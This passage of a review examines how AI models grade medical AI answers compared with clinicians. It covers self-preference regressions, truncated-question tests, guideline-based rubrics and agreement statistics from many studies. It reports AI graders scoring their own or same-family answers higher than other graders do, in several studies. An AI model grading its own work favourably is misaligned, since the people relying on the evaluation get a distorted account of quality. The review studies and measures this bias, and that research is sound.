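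Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with both problems in one regression. In simplified form:

AI score = grader's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for the same model family

The slope shows how strongly the grader's scores change with the human scores. In the paper's example, the slope is 0.8, the leniency is zero and the bonus for the grader's own answers is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the grader gives a competitor's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. With real scores for 5,364 general, non-medical texts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive bonus for their own answers, while the small model Llama 3 8B had a negative one.

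The method works only if the human scores measure quality correctly. If physicians undervalue a certain kind of answer, a model that writes such answers and rates them highly will appear biased. The regression can't settle a dispute between clinicians and AI graders because it assumes the clinicians are right.

A grader's factual errors can also look like self-preference. A model that wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy will recommend it and then approve that recommendation when grading its own answer, but it would approve the same mistake in any other answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how a grader scores its own wrong answers with how it scores the wrong answers of a similarly capable model. The paper counts only the extra leniency towards the grader's own answers as self-preference.

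### Grading answers to unfinished questions

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* shows how much the adjustment for severity matters. The study cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A safe answer would point out that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. When one message ended at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", Gemini 3.5 Flash detected the cut but guessed the rest and answered confidently.

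GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered all 50 messages, and each then graded all 200 answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5.5 and the other graders accepted as suitably cautious.

| Answers by | GPT-5.5 as grader | Other three graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| The other three models | 83% | 78% | 5 points |

GPT-5.5 accepted its own answers 16 points more often than the other graders did. But it was 5 points more lenient towards other models' answers too, which leaves an adjusted figure of 11 points of possible self-preference. Gemini accepted its own answers only 5 points more often than the other graders did, but it was stricter than they were with other models' answers, so its adjusted figure is also 11 points. Grok was harsher than the other graders on its own answers but harsher still on other models'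 answers, so its adjusted figure is 4 points. Claude's adjusted figure is −2 points.

The evidence for a general effect is thin. The study measured the effect under all 24 ways of assigning the four graders to the four models. It was strongest when each grader was paired with its own model, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04, the lowest possible with four models. For GPT-5.5 alone, the confidence interval includes zero. The truncation was also crude, and 14 of the 33 messages the author checked were still answerable.

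When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, it judged 14% of its own answers overconfident, the second-best result of the four models. The other three graders put the figure at 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 to third. Removing a model's own grader is sensible, but it leaves each model with a different set of graders. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient of the four graders, so part of its drop comes from losing a lenient grader rather than from self-preference.

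Using more AI graders didn't solve the problem of leniency. All four AI graders accepted the same 31 of the 50 answers that clinicians also checked, but the stricter of the two independent clinicians accepted only 74% of those 31, and the more lenient one 84%. Across all 50 answers, the two clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. They may have differed because there are two defensible policies, asking before advising and giving conditional advice straight away. The author, Koyar Afrasyab, was a third rater and founded the company that paid for the study, but the comparison with the two independent clinicians doesn't depend on his ratings.

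### Newer models still prefer their own answers

Developers have since replaced the models in all these comparisons with newer ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the 620 questions that Feng and colleagues had published. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. The main measure of bias is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank its own model gave it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is +2.

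Ranking removes the effect of a grader's severity, because every grader must assign each place from first to eighth exactly once. Both terms also refer to the same answer, so writing good answers gives a model no advantage. All eight models ranked their own answers too high, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

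When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models are unlikely to be favoring answers because they carry their own names. A simpler possibility is that each model writes and grades by the same criteria. If those criteria require a long list of drug interactions, the model will include one in its own answer and mark down answers without one, even when the names are hidden.

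*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias also occurred when graders used HealthBench's written criteria. One small Gemma model from Google overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed the user's instructions.

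No physicians ranked the eight models' answers, so the 1.22 places measure only how far each model's ranking of its own answers differs from other AI models' rankings, which may share the same errors about what doctors need. The other seven graders also included a second model from the same company. If the two models favor some of the same qualities in an answer, the true self-preference is larger than the measured one, and a hospital that wants an independent grader would do better to choose one from a different company.

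## Guidelines and rubrics: whether a shared standard brings graders together

Self-preference in the strict sense can't explain why Gemini preferred the AI-written dermatology plans. Another possible reason is that AI graders reward following published guidelines, while clinicians reward practical judgement about what will work for a particular patient. If so, clinicians should give less credit than AI graders do to text that merely follows guidelines, and graders who share a written standard should agree more.

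### Kenyan physicians prefer AI answers

Physicians in Kenya gave AI answers far higher marks than clinicians' answers, even for following guidelines. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 vignettes, short cases that nurses wrote from their own work. Fifty-one Kenyan doctors and five AI models supplied the answers, and six family physicians graded them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without knowing who had written them. The table shows five of the criteria, with higher scores always better.

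| Criterion | Doctors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limited harm if wrong | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Suits local conditions | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |

The model o3, which the Indian dermatologists had ranked eleventh of twelve authors, had the highest average on most criteria. This is good evidence that clinicians do not generally favor human colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that the AI answers' length and structure may have revealed their source, but the physicians still preferred them. However, the graders had 10 to 16 years' experience, while most of the doctors who wrote answers had less than one year. The dermatologists had been grading colleagues of similar standing, and senior physicians may be more willing to give junior doctors low marks.

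Results from Rwanda are mixed. Mwaniki and colleagues cite a Rwandan benchmark in which AI models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, but clinicians in the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues rated human-written answers higher.

The Kenyan doctors and the AI models also had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, typically for 10 to 15 minutes per case, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines where appropriate. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. A 100-word note has little room for everything a guideline recommends, so the doctors' low scores for guidelines and omissions may partly reflect brevity.

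The two physicians who graded each answer often disagreed, with weighted kappas (which give partial credit for near misses) between −0.10 and 0.55. Such disagreement makes individual scores unreliable, but it can't produce a gap of at least 1.4 points on guidelines across about 500 cases.

The physician graders clearly valued conformity with guidelines when asked to grade it. They saw no conflict between that and practicality, since they also rated o3 above the doctors on suitability for local conditions. Still, the gap between the doctors and the models was much smaller on that criterion than on guidelines, as one would expect if practical judgement is the doctors' relative strength. No AI system graded the answers, so the study can't show whether an AI grader would have given guidelines even more weight.

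### Correct by the guideline, but not what the clinician would do

A few studies have measured both guideline conformity and clinicians' own preferences on the same AI output. The clearest is *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, in which critical care physicians reviewed AI recommendations on breathing support against patients' charts. They found the recommendations consistent with guidelines in 95% of cases but fully agreed with them in only 65%. So in at least 30% of cases, the physicians judged a recommendation consistent with guidelines but didn't fully agree with it. They explained that guidelines can't account for every feature of a complex patient.

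In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) assessed practicality separately from other qualities. The AI system AMIE interviewed 98 patients by text chat before their appointments at a Boston clinic and drafted management plans that neither the patients nor their clinicians saw. Blinded physicians later compared these plans with the clinicians' own. Their ratings did not differ significantly for appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

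Style is an unlikely cause, because Gemini had put all the plans into the same template and the graders guessed the author correctly only 59% of the time. A difference in information may be a cause, since the clinicians had met the patients and received AMIE's notes, while AMIE had only the chat.

Clinicians rarely mention guidelines when they explain a preference in their own words. In MedArena, where clinicians voted on answers to their own questions, Wu and colleagues collected reasons for 153 votes. About a third cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. A single category covering references and up-to-date guidelines came up less often. But a clinician who calls an answer accurate may mean that it matches the guideline.

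Clinicians seem to rely on guidelines more when they have to write down a standard than when they treat patients. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) could trace roughly 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or similar authority. Large studies of actual care find that it follows guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. The first figure measures written criteria and the second measures care, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Kaul and Khurshid also cite research in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that some departures are deliberate.

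AI models sometimes depart from guidelines in the same cases where clinicians do. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared an AI model's recommendations for 30 patients with those of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who plan cancer treatment together. Both followed German guidelines completely in 17 cases. The AI model was more likely to depart from the guidelines when the board did, and it departed seriously in only one case where the board followed them completely.

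These studies support half of the explanation. They show that clinicians want more than guideline conformity, and that practicality is part of what they want, but not that AI graders give practicality less weight. Testing that would take a study in which clinicians and AI graders gave overall scores to the same plans, and independent assessors rated each plan separately for guideline conformity and practicality. If the explanation is right, conformity should predict the AI graders' scores better than the clinicians', and practicality should predict the clinicians' scores better. No published study seems to have tested this.

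### Nine leaflets on intensive care

A Japanese study of patient leaflets is a weak example of graders disagreeing about guideline-based text. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, Hata, Oami and colleagues (2026) had AI models write nine leaflets explaining post-intensive care syndrome, the physical and mental problems that can follow a stay in intensive care. The prompt included a section of a clinical guideline for five of the leaflets but not for the other four. Ten people graded the leaflets. GPT-4o also graded them, once in the role of an emergency doctor and once as a patient's relative.

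The weighted kappa between the people and GPT-4o was −0.423 when GPT-4o had the doctor role and −0.276 when it had the relative's role. GPT-4o's verdicts in the two roles agreed closely, at 0.818, so they differed far less from each other than from the people's verdicts.

Nine leaflets are too few to establish a reversal. The researchers' chart compares ranks from 1 to 9. If they calculated kappa from those ranks, kappa behaves much like a rank correlation, which with nine items has to be below about −0.7 to be statistically significant.

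The human graders scored ten criteria, while GPT-4o scored six broader ones. Five of the ten human graders were physicians, two were physical therapists, one was a nurse and two had no medical job, but the researchers compared GPT-4o's "doctor" with the whole group. The physicians gave slightly lower scores than the lay graders.

The human verdict is less reliable than it looks. Hata and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.903 for the ten people, with a confidence interval from 0.869 to 0.930. Calculating it over ninety items, one for each leaflet on each criterion, would give almost exactly that interval, whereas using only the nine leaflets would give a much wider one, from about 0.77 to 0.97. The high correlation may therefore mainly reflect everyone giving better marks for harmlessness than for readability, rather than agreement on which leaflet was best.

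Selection made agreement harder to find because the leaflets that remained differed little in quality. The researchers started with 72 texts, kept the longest from each combination of model and prompt, and removed seven of the remaining 16 after expert review, which left nine acceptable leaflets. When GPT-4o graded all 72 texts, it placed those nine among the better ones, so its grades partly matched the researchers' judgment of which texts were poor.

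The guideline doesn't seem to explain why the graders disagreed. The human graders' favourite was a leaflet by Llama 3, and GPT-4o favoured one of its own, but both models had used the same step-by-step prompt and the guideline. Both the human graders and GPT-4o tended to give lower marks to leaflets written from a simple prompt without the guideline. GPT-4o wrote three of the nine leaflets, so a preference for its own writing is at least as plausible an explanation. It also translated all nine into Japanese.

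### Two AI graders, one rubric, 158 points apart

In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) found that two AI graders did not give similar scores even though they used the same rubric. Four AI models chose stents and other devices for 40 invented patients with diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then graded every answer on six criteria, each worth up to two points, for a maximum of 480 points per model. No clinicians graded the answers, because Dinc and Ardic wanted to study disagreement between AI graders rather than their accuracy.

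| Answers by | Claude's score | GPT-4o's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 | −46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 | +5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 | −158 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 | +31 |

The intraclass correlation between the two graders was 0.153. Self-preference doesn't account for this, since each grader ranked the other's answers above its own.

In Dinc and Ardic's table, the two graders, GPT-4o and Claude, ranked the models differently. Claude scored itself, GPT-4o and Gemini near the top and Llama far below, while GPT-4o scored Gemini lowest. Claude gave Gemini 431 points, or 90%, ten points fewer than it gave its own answers. These scores contradict Dinc and Ardic's statement that both graders separated the models into the same two tiers, with GPT-4o and Claude at 85% or more and Gemini and Llama at 63% or less.

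The disagreement about Gemini apparently arose because it mixed up cases. Each model received all 40 in one session, and at least 15 of Gemini's answers addressed the wrong one. Dinc and Ardic conclude that Claude gave partial credit for good clinical reasoning even when it concerned the wrong patient, while GPT-4o scored such answers close to zero. They call these approaches "reasoning quality" and "context fidelity" and consider both defensible.

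The scores suggest that Claude may instead have missed the mix-up, although it had the text of each case. It gave Gemini 78 of 80 points for guideline concordance. Since it deducted only two points, it must have given full marks to at least 13 of the 15 misdirected answers. It also gave Gemini 79 of 80 for matching the device to the patient's anatomy, which makes little sense if Claude knew that 15 of the answers were about other patients.

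The mix-up can't explain the whole gap either. Each answer could earn up to two points per criterion, so 15 answers can account for a difference of at most 30 points on each criterion. GPT-4o's scores were lower by 36 points for guideline concordance, 38 for anatomy, 33 for recognising contraindications and 35 for factual errors. If only 15 answers were misdirected, at least 22 points of the difference across the four criteria came from other answers. Each grader scored each answer only once, so some of the difference could disappear or reverse on a second run.

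The graders gave Gemini 78 and 42 points for guideline concordance, even though the standard is published. A treatment can match a guideline and still be wrong for the patient, so a grader has to check both. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that AI models recognised guideline recommendations in a conversation more often than they applied them in their own replies. It tested models as advisers rather than graders, but an AI grader could have the same weakness.

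The graders agreed on one case with a very specific danger. The patient had an aneurysm and had suffered a brain haemorrhage three weeks earlier. The usual device requires two anti-clotting drugs, and these could cause another bleed. Both graders gave Llama zero for failing to recognise this danger.

More specific questions might therefore help. Google Research compared conventional rating scales for health answers with rubrics of precise yes-or-no questions, and found that graders agreed with each other significantly more when using the yes-or-no questions. A version adapted to each health question kept the high agreement and cut grading time by more than half. In the endovascular study, an initial question asking whether the answer concerned the right patient would have exposed the problem. The rubric's writers would still have had to decide how many points a good answer about the wrong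 patient deserves.

### A proposal to grade against dated guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, propose basing scores on guidelines instead of expert opinion. They argue that HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, could turn regional habits and personal quirks into a standard, and that it gives little attention to neglected tropical diseases. Under their proposal, each criterion would link to a particular version of a guideline. Scores would also depend on the strength of the evidence as rated by GRADE, a system that grades certainty from high to very low. A "contextual override" would allow exceptions where local circumstances require them.

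Weighting criteria by the certainty of their evidence can change which answer scores higher. In a hypothetical scheme, a criterion is worth four points if its evidence has high certainty, two if low, and one if very low. Answer A names the right drug (high certainty) but omits a blood test (low) and a follow-up visit (very low). Answer B includes the test and the visit but names the wrong drug. B meets two of the three criteria and A meets only one, but A scores four points and B scores three.

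That result seems right, but the same scheme could undervalue emergency advice. GRADE measures how well research supports a recommendation, not how much harm ignoring it would do. The evidence for calling an ambulance may be weak because no one would run a trial that withheld one. A safe scoring system would need a separate weight for potential harm.

Mutisya and colleagues haven't shown that their scheme improves agreement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies their work as a proposal with no evaluation. Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) have since built an AI grader on a similar principle. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, they turned 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into patient cases with model answers. The AI grader compares each treatment plan with the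 recommendation and places it in one of four categories, from acceptable to a major deviation such as an unsafe dose.

The grader chose the same category as a physician for 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89%). This is encouraging, but the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 cases, so agreement on new cases may be lower. Chance agreement was also probably high. If 80% of the plans were acceptable, two graders who each randomly labeled 80% of them acceptable would agree on about two-thirds. The physicians found only one major deviation, so the comparison hardly tests whether the grader catches dangerous plans.

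More troubling, the grader accepted only 50.5% of the plans that nine primary care physicians wrote for the 200 cases. After the physicians read an AI system's recommendation and revised their plans, the grader accepted 70.0%. Most of the rejected plans left something out rather than proposing anything unsafe, and more than half of the cases called for hospital or specialist care.

Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests. An AI model can easily list every test and referral in the guideline, whereas a physician chooses the next useful step and waits for the result. Padding a plan with extra words barely changed its score, but adding more recommended actions could raise it. The researchers also checked the grader only against physicians' ratings of AI plans, so no one knows whether physicians would have rejected half of their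 colleagues' plans.

Guideline scores can also depend on memory. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia* found that AI models gave guideline-compliant answers to 91% of questions about managing abnormal blood fats, compared with 72% for professors and 50% for specialists. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of better clinical reasoning, because the models may have seen the guidelines in training, while the doctors had to answer from memory.

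### Guidelines that conflict, expire or treat one disease at a time

Guidelines differ between countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues found 82 topics on which the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice gave different advice, and wrote 731 pairs of cases to test the differences. Without access to either edition, Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the international ones. A grader that used the wrong edition would mark down correct answers. Both editions also come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems. Mutisya and colleagues can avoid these problems by using Kenyan guidelines for Kenyan patients, but their scores would not be comparable across countries.

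They also go out of date. Between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 of the 354 American articles changed in ways that affected patient care. Recording the version, as Mutisya and colleagues propose, would at least show which standard a grader had used. A hospital would still have to update its rubric and regrade old answers before it could compare them with new ones.

Patients with several illnesses pose a harder problem, because most guidelines cover one disease. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat who had trouble taking all her medicines. One of them, diltiazem, was making her ankles swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Her physician replaced diltiazem with another drug, reduced the furosemide and simplified her regimen, which treated both the heart condition and the swelling. Given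 the same case, OpenEvidence wrote a plan, which it described as guideline-directed, that raised the dose of furosemide and added two kinds of drug.

A grader with only the heart failure guideline might well prefer OpenEvidence's plan because it includes more of the recommended drugs. The contextual override is meant for cases like this, but a grader must recognise that diltiazem caused the swelling before applying it. The guideline doesn't supply that judgement, so clinicians and AI graders who accept the same guideline could still disagree about when to set it aside.

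## Tasks on which AI graders come close to physicians

In several studies, AI graders agreed with clinicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The tasks ranged from scoring hospital summaries to marking exam answers.

### Summaries of records and notes of appointments

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested AI graders on 40 machine-written summaries of patients' records from the University of Wisconsin. Seven physicians had scored the summaries with the PDSQI-9 rubric, and each AI grader received the same notes, summary and rubric. The researchers compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs by the AI grader. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed most closely with the physicians, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). On a second task, which used 31 lists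 of patients' diagnoses, its correlation was 0.710.

The 0.818 figure applies to the average of the two sets of scores, so it is higher than the agreement between them. The standard formula gives about 0.69 for a single set. That is close to o3-mini's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677, which is just above the customary minimum.

The correlation is also the consistency version, which ignores whether one grader's scores are higher than another's by a constant amount. Mixtral 8×22B, an open-weight model, had almost the same correlation as GPT-4o (0.733 versus 0.730) but a much lower alpha (0.429 versus 0.574), because it typically scored a point higher than the physicians. o3-mini's scores also tended to equal the physicians' or exceed them by a point.

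The narrow confidence interval suggests that the researchers pooled the scores for all the criteria, since 40 summaries alone would give an interval of about 0.66 to 0.90. Pooling may have raised the figure, as with the intensive care leaflets. It can also hide failures on single criteria, as Pakull and colleagues found in Essen. Croxford and colleagues also replaced each physician in turn with o3-mini, which didn't significantly change the panel's reliability. This is a weak test, because the other six graders stayed the same.

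Letting several copies of o3-mini discuss their scores lowered the correlation to 0.768. In one case the physicians' median score for organisation was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave a 3 because one statement was out of sequence. In the discussion, two copies praised the chronological order and settled on a 5.

An AI jury of three models did less well in *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of medical benchmarks from Stanford. Clinicians and the jury each rated 56 machine-written texts for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The table shows the intraclass correlations of the jury's ratings and two older automatic scores with the clinicians' ratings. Of the older scores, ROUGE-L counts matching words and BERTScore estimates similarity of meaning.

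| | AI jury | Clinicians with one another | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 notes of appointments | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.250 |
| 25 answers to patients | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.343 | 0.668 |
| All 56 texts | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.361 | 0.441 |

The later journal article, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), says that 0.47 may look modest but matches the agreement among clinicians. The match holds only for the combined figure. On the notes, the jury agreed with the clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with one another, and on each task one of the older scores did better than the jury. The samples are too small to settle any of these comparisons, since the jury's overall confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. Bedi and colleagues standardised each grader's scores before comparing them, which removes any tendency for one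 grader to score higher overall than another.

### Checking facts and sorting answers

Checking individual facts is simpler than scoring a whole summary. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) split doctors' and an AI model's accounts of the same 100 hospital stays into 13,290 statements. Three physicians labelled each statement as supported by the patient's record, not supported or not addressed, and the majority label became the reference. The AI grader, built on Llama 3.1, received up to 50 relevant facts from the record with each statement.

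For sentences from the machine-written accounts, the AI grader matched the reference 92.7% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. For shorter statements that each made a single claim, the figures were 88.8% and 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that their system checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compared the AI grader with a consensus and the physicians only with one another. A consensus contains less random error than one physician's labels, so it is easier to agree with. The 92.7% also comes from the best of several set-ups, which the researchers chose using the same labels.

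Physicians agreed much less about faults. Among statements that at least one physician labelled "not supported", they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. A two-to-one split among three physicians gives 33% agreement, so they were rarely unanimous that a statement was unsupported. The reference is least certain for these statements, which matter most for safety.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports similar success in checking whether summaries contain particular key facts. A jury of ten AI models agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. On summaries from a second system, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than a single physician's.

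The largest test on real patients' questions comes from the Mayo Clinic, where a chatbot answers questions from people having surgery. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, had an AI grader assess 1,285 of the chatbot's exchanges with 112 patients. The grader first decided whether the chatbot should answer the question. If so, it judged whether the answer was accurate and safe. If not, it judged whether the chatbot had properly declined. This produced four categories, and physicians sorted the exchanges into the same four. Two physicians reviewed each exchange independently, then discussed any disagreement.

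The AI grader chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. It caught 322 of the 357 exchanges that the physicians considered incorrect. It also flagged 50 that they had accepted, half of them because the answer was incomplete or not specific enough. The grader accepted slightly fewer exchanges than the physicians did (71.1% compared with 72.2%), even though it was grading a chatbot that ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It could still miss errors because it shares the chatbot's weaknesses, and testing a grader from another company would help show whether this explains the 35 it missed.

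### Nine AI graders and ten physicians mark German exam answers

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared AI graders and physicians more carefully in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question has one blank to fill with a word or short term, and five AI models answered every question, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine AI graders marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They could all see the flashcard's answer as guidance. All ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions, and two or three graded the answers to each remaining question.

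The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709 (95% confidence interval 0.668 to 0.746). The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 (0.619 to 0.754) against the majority of all ten. Pairs of individual physicians averaged 0.612, so a comparison like the one in *VeriFact* would have made Gemini look better than the physicians.

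Philipp and colleagues conclude that strong AI graders can approach physician agreement in this setting, but they caution that overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence and that the results don't show clinical safety. Gemini alone did practically as well as the best combination of five models, which scored 0.695. The other AI graders did worse, from 0.616 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.327 for the small Gemma 3 4B.

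High agreement didn't prevent bias. Four of the five models that both answered and graded accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than graders from other model families accepted them. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. The comparison doesn't adjust for how lenient each grader is overall, so the true self-preference may be smaller or larger.

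Gemini 3 Flash wrote none of the answers, but it graded those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from the same family, more leniently than graders from other families did. By the physicians' labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.0% of questions correctly and the runner-up, GPT-5 Nano, answered 56.6%. A bias of 10 points or more could change the order of two models with scores this close.

### Equal agreement, unequal caution

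The physicians abstained more often on questions they found hard, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference, because the researchers removed abstentions before calculating it.

In the invented example below, a physician and an AI grader mark the same 200 answers, half of them correct. Both graders accept incorrect answers as often as they reject correct ones.

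| | Physician | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 40 | 0 |
| Right verdicts | 136 | 170 |
| Wrong verdicts | 24 | 30 |
| Agreement when not abstaining | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The physician leaves 40 of the 200 answers for a colleague to check. The AI grader grades all 200, and nothing marks which 30 of its verdicts are wrong. But its kappa includes the 40 answers that the physician's leaves out. If those were the hardest, the AI grader probably did better than the physician on the other 160. An AI grader with the same kappa as a physician may therefore be better at grading as well as less cautious.

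In MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash never abstained on the 1,000 answers that all ten physicians marked, and it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 120 of them. A hospital that used it as a first-pass grader would get no hint about which verdicts to check.

However, AI graders that rarely abstain aren't necessarily overconfident. The instructions allowed graders to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The physician graders co-wrote the paper, and most list affiliations with neurology departments, while the flashcards cover the whole medical curriculum. A neurologist may reasonably abstain on an obstetrics question that a general-purpose model can grade.

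Abstaining is useful only if a grader does it on answers it is likely to misgrade. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 6.4% of answers, the highest rate of any AI grader, and had the lowest kappa. It abstained only slightly more often on the hardest questions (7.5%) than on the easiest (5.3%). Philipp and colleagues recommend judging a grader on its agreement and the share of answers it grades together.

### A small level shift in arthritis treatment

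In a small study of childhood arthritis, rheumatologists and GPT-5 disagreed less about treatment advice than the dermatologists and Gemini did. For *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists and GPT-5 scored a decision aid's advice on ten cases from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (excellent). GPT-5's average scores were higher than the rheumatologists' by 0.1 for factual consistency, 0.2 for safety, 0.4 for acknowledging the patient's preferences and 0.5 for appropriate treatment.

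The half-point shift is a quarter of the scale's range, and it affected which advice passed. On appropriate treatment, 70% of the rheumatologists' scores were acceptable, while the published percentages imply that GPT-5 accepted all ten recommendations. But GPT-5 also failed two recommendations on safety that every rheumatologist had scored higher.

Barbaric and colleagues found that GPT-5 was stricter about guidelines than the rheumatologists, who also relied on experience and emerging evidence. This fits the explanation from guideline conformity, but ten cases are weak evidence. Any two rheumatologists chose the same treatment in at most one case out of ten, so GPT-5 had no single expert opinion to match.

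### What the successes have in common

AI graders seem to agree with physicians more when the questions are narrow. Agreement was highest when they chose between fixed categories, such as whether a record supports a statement, and much lower for the MedHELM jury, which rated broad qualities. These studies use different texts and statistics, so a comparison within one study is more informative. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored answers about HIV from 0 to 5, and four clinicians scored nine of them. GPT-4o's kappa with the clinicians was 0.65 for factual knowledge, 0.53 for reasoning and 0.38 for understanding the question. On safety, it ranked the answers much as the clinicians did but scored them 1.22 points higher on average.

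A narrow question isn't enough, though. In Essen, one AI grader missed most of the faulty sections in letters, although the question was pass-or-fail. A narrow question isn't always necessary either, because the PDSQI-9 includes broad qualities such as usefulness. Croxford and colleagues stress that every criterion and point on the scale needs a precise definition, but they didn't compare their rubric with a vaguer one.

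The evidence for supplying a source text is stronger, because Chung and colleagues varied how many facts from the record their grader received. Its agreement with the physicians improved as the number of facts increased, and hadn't levelled off at the limit of 50. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues tested the effect of a model answer, and found that GPT-4o's scores rose by an average of 0.73 points when they removed it. They conclude that the model answer prevents inflated scores, but they didn't compare the higher scores with the clinicians'. With the model answer, GPT-4o had graded understanding of the question more harshly than the clinicians did, so the higher scores on that criterion might have been closer to theirs.

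A source text can't help a grader with information it doesn't contain. The AI graders that Hao and colleagues tested had the cancer patients' records but no information about follow-up phone calls, and they still favored the bot. A grader can check a statement such as "the patient had a history of lung disease" using the source text alone.

Adjusting a grader to clinicians' scores makes little difference for strong models. The correlation between o3-mini's scores and physicians' was 0.803 when the model had only instructions and 0.818 when it was given five graded examples, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on the physicians' scores raised the correlation for the small Llama 3.1 8B from 0.332 to 0.560, still below what larger models achieved without training. The MedQADE graders had no such training and worked from the physicians' written guidelines. Collaco and colleagues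 refined their grader's instructions on 132 simulated questions that physicians had labelled, but they don't report how well the grader agreed with physicians before that.

The remaining possibility is that these tests left out the comparison AI graders get wrong, which is between human and machine work. Nearly all used only machine-written text, so a grader that favoured such text would have given every item the same advantage. Its scores might be too high, but a correlation that ignores uniform shifts in scores would not reveal this. High agreement in these studies is therefore consistent with the reversals in dermatology and cancer care, where graders had to make that comparison.

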